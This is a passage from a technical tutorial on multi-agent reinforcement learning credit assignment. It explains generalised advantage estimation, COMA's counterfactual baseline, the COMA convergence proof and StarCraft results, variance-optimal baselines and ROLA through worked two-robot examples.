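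The same errors that train the critic can also tell the actors how good their actions were. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, add up the current error and the later ones with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

For the first step of the original delivery, γλ = 0.72 and the advantage is

0.5 + 0.72 × 2.2 + 0.72² × 2 = 3.12.

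The advantage is the TD(λ) target minus the critic's value, 7.12 − 4 = 3.12. With λ = 0 it would be 0.5, the one-step error, and with λ = 1 it would be 4.1, the full return minus the critic's value.

In tests on pole balancing and simulated walking, Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99. One-step errors alone were too biased and performed poorly. For the critic's targets, however, they noticed no difference between TD(λ) and full returns. COMA applies TD(λ), with λ = 0.8, only to the critic's targets, so results about λ in one method do not carry over directly to the other.

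The weights also determine how much a delayed outcome affects the advantage of an earlier action. In the earlier example, a load falls at step 50 because of a bad grip at step 10. With γ = 0.99, the error at step 50 enters the advantage at step 10 with a weight of about 0.09 if λ is 0.95, and less than 0.0001 if λ is 0.8. With the lower λ, the grip is penalized only if the critic has learned that a bad grip usually ends badly. The predicted value then drops at step 10, which produces an error at that step.

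But this procedure assigns credit only over time. Every robot involved in the delivery receives the same 3.12 for the first step, including one that got in the way. In some versions of MAPPO, the critic's input includes features of the agent it is training, so the numbers may differ slightly between agents. Those differences reflect what each agent observes and don't measure what its action contributed.

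The order of the updates also matters. Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages with the critic's old values before training the critic. If the critic were first trained to fit this one delivery perfectly, its values would be 8.1, 9 and 10, all three errors would be zero, and the actors would learn nothing from their success.

### Fresh and replayed experience

On-policy methods such as COMA train on episodes from the current policies and then discard them. MAPPO makes several passes over each batch before discarding it. Off-policy methods such as MADDPG store experience in a replay buffer and sample from it many times, so they need less interaction with the environment.

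A one-step Q target can safely use old experience because the stored reward and next state show what followed a particular joint action, and the current policies can supply the next action. In MADDPG, target copies of all the actors choose it. A record of only one agent's action can go out of date as its teammates' policies change, so training a local critic on old data would keep fitting it to the average results of their earlier policies.

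Longer targets are a problem even for a central critic, because they contain rewards that followed from actions the current policies might no longer choose. One remedy gives less weight to later steps that the current policies would be unlikely to produce. In *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025), the factor for each later step is λ times the product of the probabilities all agents now give their stored actions. This product shrinks quickly as the team grows, so much of the benefit of looking further ahead is lost. If λ is 0.8 and each agent gives its stored action a probability of 0.8, the factor is 0.26 for five agents and 0.09 for ten.

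The correction may not always be worth making. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse et al., 2026) compared six critic designs on 14 single-agent tasks, using about 27,000 training runs with randomly chosen settings. On the seven tasks with continuous actions, the best design trained on TD(λ) targets from replayed episodes with no correction. Replay also beat fresh data when both used sequences of 32 steps, but neither longer sequences nor a larger λ helped within the ranges tested. The replay versions also used larger batches and a different update schedule, so the gain may not come from replay alone. These experiments also could not test the effect of every agent's stored actions growing out of date together, as happens in a team.

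### Three curves to watch

The value loss is the most common measure of how well a critic is learning, but it is easy to misread because it depends on the scale of the rewards and can rise when the team improves. In the StarCraft tasks of Foerster and colleagues, winning earns 200 points plus the team's remaining health. If the critic has seen only defeats and predicts a value near zero at the final step, the first win produces a squared error of more than 40,000.

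Comparing losses between methods is also risky because each method trains on the data its own policies produce. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports that two alternative critic designs had a lower average loss than an ordinary shared critic late in training in 11 of 16 video games, but it uses this result only to check that the alternatives were not harder to fit.

Explained variance removes the effect of scale by comparing the critic's errors with the spread of the returns G:

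EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

An explained variance near 1 means the critic accounts for almost all the differences between returns, and 0 means it does no better than a constant guess. In the original delivery, the critic scores −0.55 because its errors vary more than the returns of 8.1, 9 and 10. But explained variance ignores a constant error. A critic that predicted 4.1, 5 and 6 would score 1 despite being 4 points too low at every step.

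A third curve, plotting the average predicted value against the average return, would show that gap. It would also show drift, in which predictions keep rising or falling while returns stay level. For example, no value in the delivery task can exceed 10, so a prediction of 15 is wrong. CleanMARL logs the critic's loss and the size of its gradients, but users would have to add the other two measures themselves.

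If value estimates drift, the usual responses are to update the target network more slowly or to add a second Q network, which helps counter overestimation. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) uses both, giving each agent two Q networks and two slowly updated copies.

A critic can predict returns accurately even when the team performs badly. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the critic in one variant of PPO had an explained variance above 0.95 late in each run, after the reward had already collapsed. That figure was also measured on the training batch, which a critic can memorise. Measuring explained variance on new episodes before the critic trains on them is a fairer test.

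### What makes a team's critic harder to train

Any critic has to track a changing policy, but in a team all the policies change at once. If each of ten agents makes its chosen action 20% more likely, the joint action becomes 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as likely. Small individual changes can therefore shift the values substantially. In training curves, explained variance drops after the policies change, and the predicted values lag the returns.

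One response is to train the critic faster than the actors. COMA's convergence proof assumes that the policies change slowly enough relative to the critic. In COMA's implementation, the critic takes a gradient step for every time step in a batch of episodes, and then the actors take one step for the whole batch.

Yu and colleagues also rescale the critic's targets using a running mean and standard deviation, and convert its predictions back before computing advantages. This never hurt performance in their tests and often improved it. It was essential in the game Spread, where returns range from below −200 to 0. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes a simpler option, rescaling the rewards during training and reporting results on the original scale.

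Yu and colleagues also limit how far the critic's predictions can move on each batch. Their loss is the larger of two squared errors, one for the new prediction and the other for that prediction clipped to within ε of the old one. Suppose the old value is 4, the return is 8.1 and ε is 0.2. Once the prediction passes 4.2, the second error is larger and constant, so this example stops raising the prediction. In StarCraft, an ε of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently high final results, while values of at least 0.2 often did worse.

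Reusing data less often also helped. MAPPO consistently learned poorer policies in StarCraft with 15 passes over each batch than with 5 or 10. Splitting each batch into four parts was worse still, and MAPPO then solved none of the maps selected for that test. Yu and colleagues suggest that fewer passes and tighter limits help because they keep the agents' policies from changing too fast. This is plausible, but the same settings also control the actors' updates, so the experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from a better critic.

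A Q critic's value loss can be misleading when some joint actions are rarely tried, because the loss covers only the joint actions the team took, while individual credit depends on those it did not take. Suppose both robots in the lifting example lift with probability 0.95, so they both wait only once in 400 decisions on average. If the critic values that outcome at 6 instead of 2, the mistake adds only 0.04 to the average loss. Yet when robot 1 waits, the critic rates waiting above lifting for robot 2 (6 against 4), although lifting is worth twice as much (4 against 2).

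Foerster and colleagues state that neural networks can generalise well across such large sets of inputs, but they did not test their critic's predictions for untried actions. In experiments with at most five units on a side, they reported that exploration limited the method's scaling more than the central critic did. Their actors keep a minimum probability for every action, so the critic's training data continue to include alternatives. But this minimum falls during training, and combinations of several unlikely actions remain extremely rare. A more direct check is to try some of those combinations deliberately and compare the returns with the critic's predictions.

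Finally, an error in a shared critic affects every agent. If the critic valued the second step of the delivery at 6 instead of 5, the advantage at that step would fall from 3.64 to 2.64 for all the robots. Some of the errors in separate critics might differ and partly cancel out across the team, but a shared error moves all the actors in the same wrong direction. The return could then fall suddenly, followed by a jump in the value loss.

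Raising λ in MAPPO makes the advantages less dependent on the critic but noisier. COMA uses λ only to train the critic. It computes each agent's advantage entirely from the critic's predictions, including those for actions the agent did not take, so raising λ does not reduce the actor updates' dependence on the critic.

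## Computing a counterfactual advantage for each agent: COMA

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, gives each agent its own advantage. It takes the central critic's value for the joint action and subtracts the value the team could expect if one agent drew its action again from its policy while its teammates' actions stayed fixed. Foerster and colleagues call the subtracted term a counterfactual baseline. The advantage of agent i is

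Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, aᵢ′)), summed over the agent's possible actions aᵢ′.

The formula contains the state s because Foerster and colleagues gave their critic the state. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, uses the joint history instead and calls the state version incorrect because a state critic can cause bias.

The comparison changes one action at one step. From the next step on, all the agents follow their current policies and can react to the effects of that change. Since Q predicts the return and not just the next reward, COMA can also credit actions whose rewards come later. The scout that leads its team to a rich site got no credit from its later difference rewards, but COMA can credit it when it turns towards the site. This works only if the critic has learned to predict the higher return from reaching the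 site.

### The two robots under COMA

Robot 1 lifts with probability 0.5 and robot 2 with probability 0.8. Suppose robot 1 waits and robot 2 lifts (WL), which is worth 4. If robot 1 drew its action again while robot 2 still lifted, the joint action would be LL, worth 10, or WL, with equal probability. Robot 1's baseline is therefore 7, and its advantage is 4 − 7 = −3. If robot 2 drew again while robot 1 still waited, the expected value would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6. This is robot 2's baseline, so its advantage is 4 − 3.6 = +0.4. The shared advantage was −1.8 for both robots.

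| Joint action | Probability | Shared advantage | Robot 1 under COMA | Robot 2 under COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0.4 | 4.2 | 3 | 2 |
| LW | 0.1 | −5.8 | −1 | −8 |
| WL | 0.4 | −1.8 | −3 | 0.4 |
| WW | 0.1 | −3.8 | 1 | −1.6 |

Robot 2 now gets a positive advantage whenever it lifts and a negative one whenever it waits. The shared advantage equals COMA's advantage plus the baseline minus V. For robot 2 after WL, this extra term is 3.6 − 5.8 = −2.2, because robot 1's decision to wait lowered the team's expected return by 2.2, given how robot 2 usually behaves. COMA removes this term from robot 2's update.

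Robot 2's advantage of +0.4 is small because the baseline average includes the action the robot took. With two actions, the advantage equals the probability of the other action times the difference between the two values, here 0.2 × (4 − 2). An agent therefore gets little credit for doing what it nearly always does, and a large penalty for a rare mistake, such as the −8 when robot 2 fails to help robot 1 lift.

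COMA does not remove all of a teammate's influence on an agent's advantage. Robot 1's advantage for lifting is 3 if robot 2 lifts but −1 if robot 2 waits, because two waiting robots do better than one robot lifting alone. Averaged over robot 2's actions, this advantage is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−1) = 2.2, the same as the average of the shared advantage. Robot 2's averages also stay the same, at 1.2 for lifting and −4.8 for waiting.

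COMA also does not divide the team's result into shares. After WL the robots' advantages add up to −2.6 rather than −1.8, and after LL they add up to 5 rather than 4.2. Each advantage measures the effect of one agent's action with the other agents' actions held fixed, so several agents can each get full credit for a success that needed all of them.

To see the effect on the policies, suppose each robot has one parameter z and lifts with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the learning rate is 0.1. After WL, COMA raises robot 1's probability of lifting from 0.5 to about 0.537 and robot 2's from 0.8 to about 0.801. The shared advantage would raise robot 1's probability to only 0.522 and lower robot 2's to 0.794.

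### One training iteration

Training starts with the agents playing a batch of episodes under their current policies. At each step, an agent's actor receives its latest observation, its previous action and a number that identifies the agent. The actor is a recurrent network, so it keeps a summary of the history from step to step. It outputs a probability for every action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. All agents share one set of actor parameters. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 30 entries, one per agent per episode, so a batch held ten episodes for a team of three and six for a team of five.

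To keep the agents exploring, the actor gives every action a probability of at least ε/|U|, where |U| is the number of actions. Foerster and colleagues lowered ε from 0.5 to 0.02 over the first 750 training episodes. With ten actions, the minimum probability falls from 5% to 0.2%.

To train the critic, the program next uses the target network to compute TD(λ) targets for the whole batch. It then updates the critic at each time step, from the last to the first. The loss compares each target only with the critic's output for the action the agent took.

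The program then runs the updated critic once for each agent and time step to get the values of all the agent's possible actions. In StarCraft, the critic's input combined the state with the agent's own observation. After WL, an exact critic would give the robots these values:

| Agent under evaluation | Teammate's action in the input | Output for Lift | Output for Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | Lift | 10 | 4 |
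| Robot 2 | Wait | 4 | 2 |

The actor has already computed the probabilities, so each baseline is just a weighted sum of a row. The program can process all agents and time steps in one batch. The value of WL appears in both rows, as robot 1's Wait and as robot 2's Lift. A trained network computes these two numbers from different inputs, and nothing in COMA forces them to be equal.

Finally, the program multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's action, sums the products over all agents and time steps, and updates the actors once. It must treat the advantages as constants, even though the baseline contains the policy's probabilities. It then discards the batch and starts again.

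COMA thus computes its advantages after training the critic on the same data. This order would be a mistake with generalised advantage estimation, which compares predictions with returns, but not with COMA, which compares the critic's outputs for different actions. Suppose that luck raises the return after WL from 4 to 6 and the critic fits it perfectly. Robot 2's baseline rises to 5.2 and its advantage to 0.8. A fifth of the extra 2 points still affects the update, because the baseline rises by only the rest.

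Foerster and colleagues tested COMA only on tasks with a finite set of actions. For continuous actions, they suggest either estimating the baseline from randomly sampled alternative actions or choosing forms of policy and critic that allow it to be calculated exactly with a formula.

### Why the baseline leaves the average update unchanged

The robots' average advantages stayed the same in the example because COMA's baseline averages over the agent's own actions, so it does not depend on the action the agent took. The earlier proof for baselines therefore applies, and the baseline adds zero to the gradient on average. For example, when robot 1 waits, robot 2's baseline is 3.6. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the single parameter z is 0.2 for lifting and −0.8 for waiting, so the baseline's average contribution is 0.8 × 3.6 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 3.6 × 0.8 = 0.

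The baseline depends on the policy's parameters, since it contains πᵢ, but the proof still holds because the policy gradient doesn't differentiate the baseline. The proof also holds when the critic is wrong, because any function of the situation and the teammates' actions can serve as a baseline. But the Q(s, a) term depends on the agent's own action, so a critic that ranks the actions wrongly can still move the policy in the wrong direction.

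### No default action and no circular payoff

A difference reward requires the designer to choose a default action for each agent. When robot 1 waits, a default of Wait gives robot 2 a difference reward of 2 for lifting and 0 for waiting. A default of Lift gives it 0 and −2, while COMA gives it advantages of 0.4 and −1.6. Lifting is 2 better than waiting in all three cases, so the choice of baseline only shifts both values by the same amount. COMA's baseline shifts them so that their average under the current policy is zero: 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0. The designer doesn't have to choose a default action, because COMA weights robot 2's actions by their probabilities under that policy.

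COMA does not need a simulator either, because it computes the difference, as Amato puts it, "from a learned critic rather than from a model of the environment".

Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility was also based on averaging over the policy. Tumer and Wolpert explain in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that the name loosely reflects its comparison of an agent's actual action with its average action. Using this utility as a payoff is circular, because the payoff depends on the policy that the agent is learning from it. In the robot example, suppose robot 2 learns from its payoffs of 0.4 and −1.6 and begins to lift 99% of the time. When robot 1 waits, the payoffs are now 0.02 and −1.98, so the values that robot 2 learned are out of date. The average payoff also doesn't measure progress, because it is zero under every policy, including always lifting and always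 waiting.

COMA avoids the circularity because its objective is still the team's return. The advantages only weight one update. After the policy changes, the program computes new ones from the next batch.

The circularity is not always a serious obstacle in practice. Tumer and Wolpert gave the aristocrat utility to agents that each decided whether one faulty device should join a group, with the goal of choosing a group whose errors cancelled out. The agents kept running estimates of the payoff from each of their two actions and gave recent results more weight, so outdated payoffs gradually lost their influence. With 100 devices, these agents did better than both agents with the plain team reward and a greedy search. Their lead over the search grew with the number of devices, up to a factor of twenty with 1,000. However, the team's score was a known formula, which made the counterfactual payoffs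 easy to calculate.

### The convergence lemma

Foerster and colleagues also prove that COMA converges, under certain assumptions. With the baseline gone from the expected gradient, what remains for the whole team is the gradient of the joint policy. This is the ordinary policy gradient for a single agent whose actions are the joint actions, so a theorem about single agents applies. Foerster and colleagues take it from Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, which dates from 1999. The resulting lemma states that, with probability 1,

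lim inf ‖∇J‖ = 0 as the number of updates grows.

This means that the size of the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. It may not stay close to zero, but Konda and Tsitsiklis show that it does if the actor's parameters remain bounded.

Foerster and colleagues describe this as convergence to a locally optimal policy. Konda and Tsitsiklis more cautiously write that a vanishing gradient "usually" means a local optimum in practice. The gradient can also vanish because the policies have become nearly deterministic, as probably happened to the teams that settled on CC in the Climb Game.

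The theorem has conditions that COMA's StarCraft implementation doesn't meet:

| What the theorem assumes | What COMA used in StarCraft |
|---|---|
| The critic is a weighted sum of features, and the features match the actor | A neural network with several layers |
| The critic learns from TD(1) targets | TD(λ) targets with λ = 0.8 |
| Step sizes shrink towards zero, and the actor's shrink faster than the critic's | A learning rate of 0.0005 for both |
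| The policy chooses actions from the state | Each agent chooses from its own history |

The theorem requires the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's to approach zero. The critic takes many more steps than the actors, which brings the learning rates closer to this condition than they appear, but a fixed number of extra steps doesn't satisfy it. For targets with λ below 1, Konda and Tsitsiklis prove the weaker result that for any small tolerance, there is some λ close enough to 1 that the gradient repeatedly falls below the tolerance, so the result doesn't guarantee this for λ = 0.8. They nevertheless expected values below 1 to work better in practice, because the critic's parameters would vary much less.

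The condition on the critic's features is the most restrictive for a team. The expected gradient depends on Q only through its average product with the derivatives of log π, one for each actor parameter, so the critic doesn't have to represent Q in full. However, its features must be able to reproduce every weighted sum of those derivatives. Foerster and colleagues call such a critic compatible.

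For a team, log π is a sum with one term per agent, so the smallest compatible critic is also a sum in which each term depends on one agent's action. Under such a critic, the teammates' terms cancel out of COMA's advantage. Robot 2's advantages would be the earlier averages, 1.2 for lifting and −4.8 for waiting, whatever robot 1 did. Konda and Tsitsiklis allow additional features, so a critic that captures how the robots' actions combine can also qualify. But the guarantee holds without such features, so it doesn't show that COMA's detailed comparisons help.

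The last condition in the table is a flaw in the proof, not just in the implementation. The proof writes the joint policy as π(a | s) and sets it equal to the product of πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) over the agents. If the agents cannot observe the state, the same state can occur with different histories and so with different action probabilities. Lyu and colleagues point out that the proof is valid only in fully observable tasks. Replacing the state with the joint history corrects the equation, which is one reason for Amato's version of the formula.

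Foerster and colleagues add that the central critic is essential for their proof, but convergence does not require one, since exact local critics give the actors the same expected gradient.

### The StarCraft experiment

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in 2017 on small StarCraft battles. Each agent controlled one unit, and the game's built-in program controlled an opposing team of the same units. The four maps had three marines a side (3m), five marines (5m), five wraiths, which are flying units (5w), or two dragoons and three zealots (2d_3z). An agent could move in a chosen direction, attack a particular enemy, stop or do nothing. At each step, every agent received the same reward, which was the damage done to the enemy minus half the damage taken, plus 10 points for each kill and a bonus for winning.

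Earlier work on these battles had mostly used one controller that received the full state. Foerster and colleagues instead limited each agent's view to the firing range of its unit. When a player orders an attack on a distant enemy, StarCraft normally finds a route and moves the unit into range first, but the agents could attack only enemies already within range. They also couldn't tell a dead enemy from one out of sight, so they could waste a turn attacking a target that no longer existed. The limited view lowered the win rate on 5m from 98% to 66% for a simple hand-written rule that sent the units forward and had them all attack one enemy at a time.

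Four other methods used the same actor design and the same λ:

| Method | What the critic estimates | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| IAC-V | V from the agent's own history | Temporal-difference error |
| IAC-Q | Q from the agent's own history and action | Q minus its average over the agent's actions |
| Central-V | V from the state and all observations | Temporal-difference error |
| Central-QV | Q and V from central information | Q − V |
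| COMA | Q from central information | Q minus the counterfactual baseline |

IAC stands for independent actor-critic. Foerster and colleagues ran 35 trials of each method on each map, pausing learning after every 100 training episodes to evaluate the current policies over 200 games. The table gives the average win percentage over the final 1,000 evaluation games, with 95% confidence intervals. The hand-written rule had the same limited view as the agents.

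| | 3m | 5m | 5w | 2d_3z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 87 ± 3 | 81 ± 5 | 82 ± 3 | 47 ± 5 |
| Central-QV | 83 ± 5 | 71 ± 9 | 76 ± 1 | 39 ± 5 |
| Central-V | 83 ± 3 | 67 ± 5 | 65 ± 3 | 36 ± 5 |
| IAC-Q | 56 ± 6 | 58 ± 3 | 57 ± 5 | 19 ± 21 |
| IAC-V | 47 ± 3 | 63 ± 2 | 18 ± 5 | 27 ± 9 |
| Hand-written rule | 35 | 66 | 70 | 63 |

COMA had the highest average of the five learning methods on every map. The comparison with central-QV is the most direct test of credit assignment, because both methods learn a central Q and differ in what they subtract from it. COMA led central-QV by 4 points on 3m, 10 on 5m, 6 on 5w and 8 on 2d_3z. The intervals overlap on every map except 5w.

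Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, however. If the trials of the two methods were independent, the 95% interval for COMA's lead would be roughly 4 ± 6 points on 3m, 10 ± 10 on 5m, 6 ± 3 on 5w and 8 ± 7 on 2d_3z. The lead is clear on 5w, less clear on 2d_3z, borderline on 5m and uncertain on 3m. Averaged over the four maps, it is about 7 ± 3.5 points. The experiment therefore supports a moderate benefit from the counterfactual baseline, though Foerster and colleagues called the baseline "crucial".

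Even this benefit may not come entirely from better credit assignment. COMA computes both the action value and the baseline from one network, so an error that raises all of an agent's action values equally cancels out. Central-QV subtracts one learned estimate from another, and their errors need not cancel. Foerster and colleagues did not include a third method that averages the same critic's Q over all the agents' actions and uses the result as a shared baseline, which could have separated the effect of better credit assignment from that of error cancellation.

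Central-V and central-QV both give all agents the same advantage, so comparing them isolates the effect of learning Q as well as V. They tied on 3m, and central-QV led by 4 points on 5m, 11 on 5w and 3 on 2d_3z. Their intervals overlap on every map except 5w. COMA beat central-V by more than central-QV did, and the intervals for COMA and central-V overlap only on 3m.

Foerster and colleagues also report that COMA trained more steadily than central-V, and attribute this to a gradient that tends to zero as the policy settles on one action. The robot example shows the effect on the advantage. If robot 2 lifts 99% of the time, its advantage after WL is 0.02 under COMA, while the shared advantage is −2.94 because robot 1's policy has not yet settled on one action.

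The largest differences appeared between central and independent methods. IAC-Q is a useful comparison because its advantage has the same form as COMA's. Both subtract the average over the agent's own actions, but IAC-Q's critic receives only that agent's history. COMA's win rate was 23 to 31 percentage points higher. On 5m, the independent methods eventually learned reasonable policies but needed many more episodes.

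Central information may not explain the whole of this gap, although Foerster and colleagues largely attribute the gap to it. The critics also differed in other ways. The independent critics were extra outputs on the actor's recurrent network, while the central critics were separate networks without recurrence. The central critics also received more updates, one for every time step. The state also included the units' health and the time until they could fire again, which no agent could observe. A local critic with its own network and as many updates might have closed part of the gap. Lyu and colleagues later found that central and local critics usually perform about equally well, which makes this more plausible, although their tasks and implementations were different.

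The hyperparameters probably did not favour COMA much. Foerster and colleagues tuned them roughly on 5m and then kept them for the other three maps. The results were most sensitive to λ, and 0.8 worked best for both COMA and the other methods.

"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" also compares COMA's best trained agents with published results for central controllers that had a full view and the convenient attack command. On 5m, COMA's best agents won 95% of their games, against 99% and 100% for two such controllers. On 5w they won 98%, against 70% and 74%, but the two controllers had trained on a larger map. On 2d_3z they won 65%, well below the stronger controller's 90%. These figures somewhat overstate COMA's typical performance because they come from its best agents on each map. On 2d_3z, COMA averaged only 47% across trials, while the hand-written rule won 63% with the same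 limited view.

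## Reducing noise in each agent's advantage estimate

COMA's counterfactual baseline does not change an agent's average update, so it can help only by reducing the variance of individual updates, i.e. how widely they scatter around that average. In the example with two robots, it reduces the variance of robot 1's updates but increases that of robot 2's.

### The same average with different amounts of noise

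Each robot again has one parameter z, its Lift logit, and lifts with probability p. The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p when the robot lifts and −p when it waits, i.e. 0.2 and −0.8 for robot 2. Multiplying the derivative by the advantage gives one sample of the gradient:

| Joint action | Probability | Robot 2's sample with the team value V as baseline | With COMA's baseline | With the best baseline |
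|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| LW | 0.1 | 4.64 | 6.40 | 1.60 |
| WL | 0.4 | −0.36 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| WW | 0.1 | 3.04 | 1.28 | 0.32 |

A positive sample makes lifting more likely. Weighted by probability, the samples average 0.96 in all three columns. Robot 1's average is 1.10 under every baseline. The variances differ:

| Baseline | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.49 | 1.19 |
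| Team value V | 2.08 | 2.49 |
| COMA's | 0.64 | 3.40 |
| Best possible | 0.64 | 0.41 |

To estimate its mean gradient with a standard error of a tenth of the mean, robot 2 needs about 270 independent decisions with the team value as baseline, 370 with COMA's baseline and 44 with the best baseline.

COMA does badly here because robot 2 chooses one action much more often than the other. When robot 1 lifts, robot 2 usually lifts too, so COMA's baseline is 8, close to the value of 10 for lifting together. If robot 2 waits instead, its advantage is −8, and multiplying by the derivative of −0.8 gives a sample of 6.4. This happens in only one decision in ten, but it accounts for about 95% of the average squared sample. The derivative is largest for rare actions, so a good baseline has to be close to their values, but COMA's is close to the values of common actions.

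For robot 2, even using no baseline gives less noisy updates than COMA. But this result depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 100 to the reward for each of the four outcomes would make the updates without a baseline far noisier and leave the other three rows unchanged.

### Deriving the best baseline

*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen et al., 2021) splits the variance of a gradient sample into three parts, which come from the state, the teammates' actions and the agent's own action. A valid baseline does not change the mean gradient for any given state and teammates' actions, so it can change only the variance that comes from the agent's own action.

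Write g for ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) and hold everything except agent i's action fixed. The variance, summed over the actor's parameters, is

E[ (Q − b)² ‖g‖² ] − ‖E[ Q g ]‖².

The second term does not contain b. Expanding the first gives

b² E[‖g‖²] − 2b E[Q‖g‖²] + a constant,

which is a parabola in b with its minimum at

b* = E[ Q‖g‖² ] / E[ ‖g‖² ].

The best baseline, b*, is an average of the agent's action values that weights each action by its probability times its squared gradient norm, ‖g‖². Any other baseline b adds (b − b*)² E[‖g‖²] to the variance.

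With two actions, lifting has weight p(1 − p)² and waiting has weight (1 − p)p², a ratio of 1 − p to p. The best baseline therefore swaps COMA's weights. When robot 1 lifts, robot 2's best baseline is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, while COMA's is 8. When robot 1 waits, robot 2's best baseline is 2.4, while COMA's is 3.6. Robot 1 lifts half the time, so its two weights are equal and COMA's baseline is already the best one.

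With the new baseline, robot 2's advantage is 8 after LL and −2 after LW, compared with 2 and −8 under COMA. Lifting is still 10 better than waiting, but the advantages no longer average to zero under the policy. Robot 2's gradient sample is 1.6 whenever robot 1 lifts and 0.32 whenever robot 1 waits, whatever robot 2 does, so the remaining variance of 0.41 comes entirely from robot 1's choice.

The formula also qualifies Foerster and colleagues' explanation that COMA is steady because the gradient tends to zero as a policy settles on one action. If d is the difference between the values of lifting and waiting, COMA's excess variance is d²(2p − 1)²p(1 − p). This is zero for an even policy, peaks when the agent chooses one action about 85% of the time, and vanishes as the policy becomes certain. But the corresponding standard deviation shrinks more slowly than the mean gradient, dp(1 − p).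 When robot 1 lifts, this standard deviation is 1.5 times robot 2's mean gradient at p = 0.8 and almost 10 times at p = 0.99.

### How teammates add noise

Kuba and colleagues also ask how the noise depends on the size of the team. They compare a central Q critic with an exact local one, neither with a baseline. Let εⱼ be the largest size that agent j's COMA advantage can reach, and Mᵢ the largest length of agent i's gradient g. The central critic's extra variance is at most

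Mᵢ² / (1 − γ²) × Σ εⱼ², summed over agent i's teammates j.

This limit can grow in proportion to the number of teammates. With COMA's baseline, the extra variance is at most Mᵢ²εᵢ² / (1 − γ²), which contains no sum over teammates. But εᵢ can be large, for instance when one agent can undo its teammates' mistakes with a single action.

Upper limits on variance do not determine which method is noisier in a particular case. For robot 2, an exact local critic without a baseline gives a variance of 0.77. The central critic adds 0.42 without a baseline and 2.63 with COMA's baseline. The proof also sums the variances across time steps as though the steps were uncorrelated, which is rarely true within an episode.

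### The optimal baseline in practice

A real actor has thousands of parameters, and computing the length of its gradient for every possible action would be slow. Kuba and colleagues therefore minimise the variance with respect to the actor's outputs instead. For an actor that turns its outputs into probabilities with the usual softmax function, the weight of action a is proportional to

π(a) × (1 + Σ π(b)² − 2π(a)), with the sum over all the agent's actions b.

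The change takes a few lines of code, because the program already has these probabilities and a COMA critic supplies the action values. For two actions, it gives the same swapped weights as before. For continuous actions, the program must approximate the average by sampling actions from the policy, for example 1,000 of them.

Kuba and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7 and the optimal one about 43.7. They report a variance of 1,321 with no baseline, 1,015 with COMA's and 673 with the optimal one. (Their own figures give about 1,020 for COMA, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

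They then added the baseline to COMA and to a multi-agent form of PPO, and ran each method five times. COMA trained more steadily and earned more reward on three easy StarCraft maps. PPO improved on three harder maps, going from no wins to a 90% win rate on one of them. It also improved on most of four simulated robots in which separate agents controlled different parts.

The evidence that lower variance caused these gains is mixed. On one StarCraft map, the standard deviation of gradient length fell by two thirds. On the four robots it fell by only 3% to 9%, and none of those differences is clear given the reported standard errors. Gradient length is also an indirect measure of variance, since gradients of equal length can point in different directions. The PPO in these tests used a Q critic without generalised advantage estimation (GAE), because the optimal baseline needs action values.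 The results therefore show an improvement over that version of PPO, rather than over MAPPO as most people use it.

### Averaging over the teammates: ROLA

No baseline can remove the noise that comes from a teammate's choice, because that choice changes the mean gradient. Removing it requires replacing Q with its average over the teammates' actions. *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Amato, 2021) proposed a method of this kind called ROLA (Robust Local Advantage). It gives each agent a local critic Qᵢ(x, aᵢ), where x is shared information such as the state and aᵢ is the agent's own action. The advantage is this value minus its average under the agent's policy, which is COMA's formula without the teammates' actions.

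With exact values, robot 1's advantage is 2.2 for lifting and −2.2 for waiting, whatever robot 2 does. Both actions produce a gradient sample of 1.1, so the variance falls from COMA's 0.64 to 0. Robot 2's advantage is 1.2 for lifting and −4.8 for waiting, which produce samples of 0.24 and 3.84. Its variance is 2.07, lower than COMA's 3.40 but five times as high as with the optimal baseline, because its own lopsided policy still causes noise. Subtracting the optimally weighted average of the local values, 2.2 for robot 2, would combine the two ideas and reduce both variances to zero, although with more than two actions some noise would usually remain.

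As in independent actor-critic, each local critic has to adapt as its teammates' policies change, so ROLA adds a central critic to help train the local critics. To compute a local critic's training target, ROLA samples the next joint action from a softmax over the central critic's values, which makes higher-valued joint actions more likely. The target then uses the local critic's value for agent i's part of that joint action.

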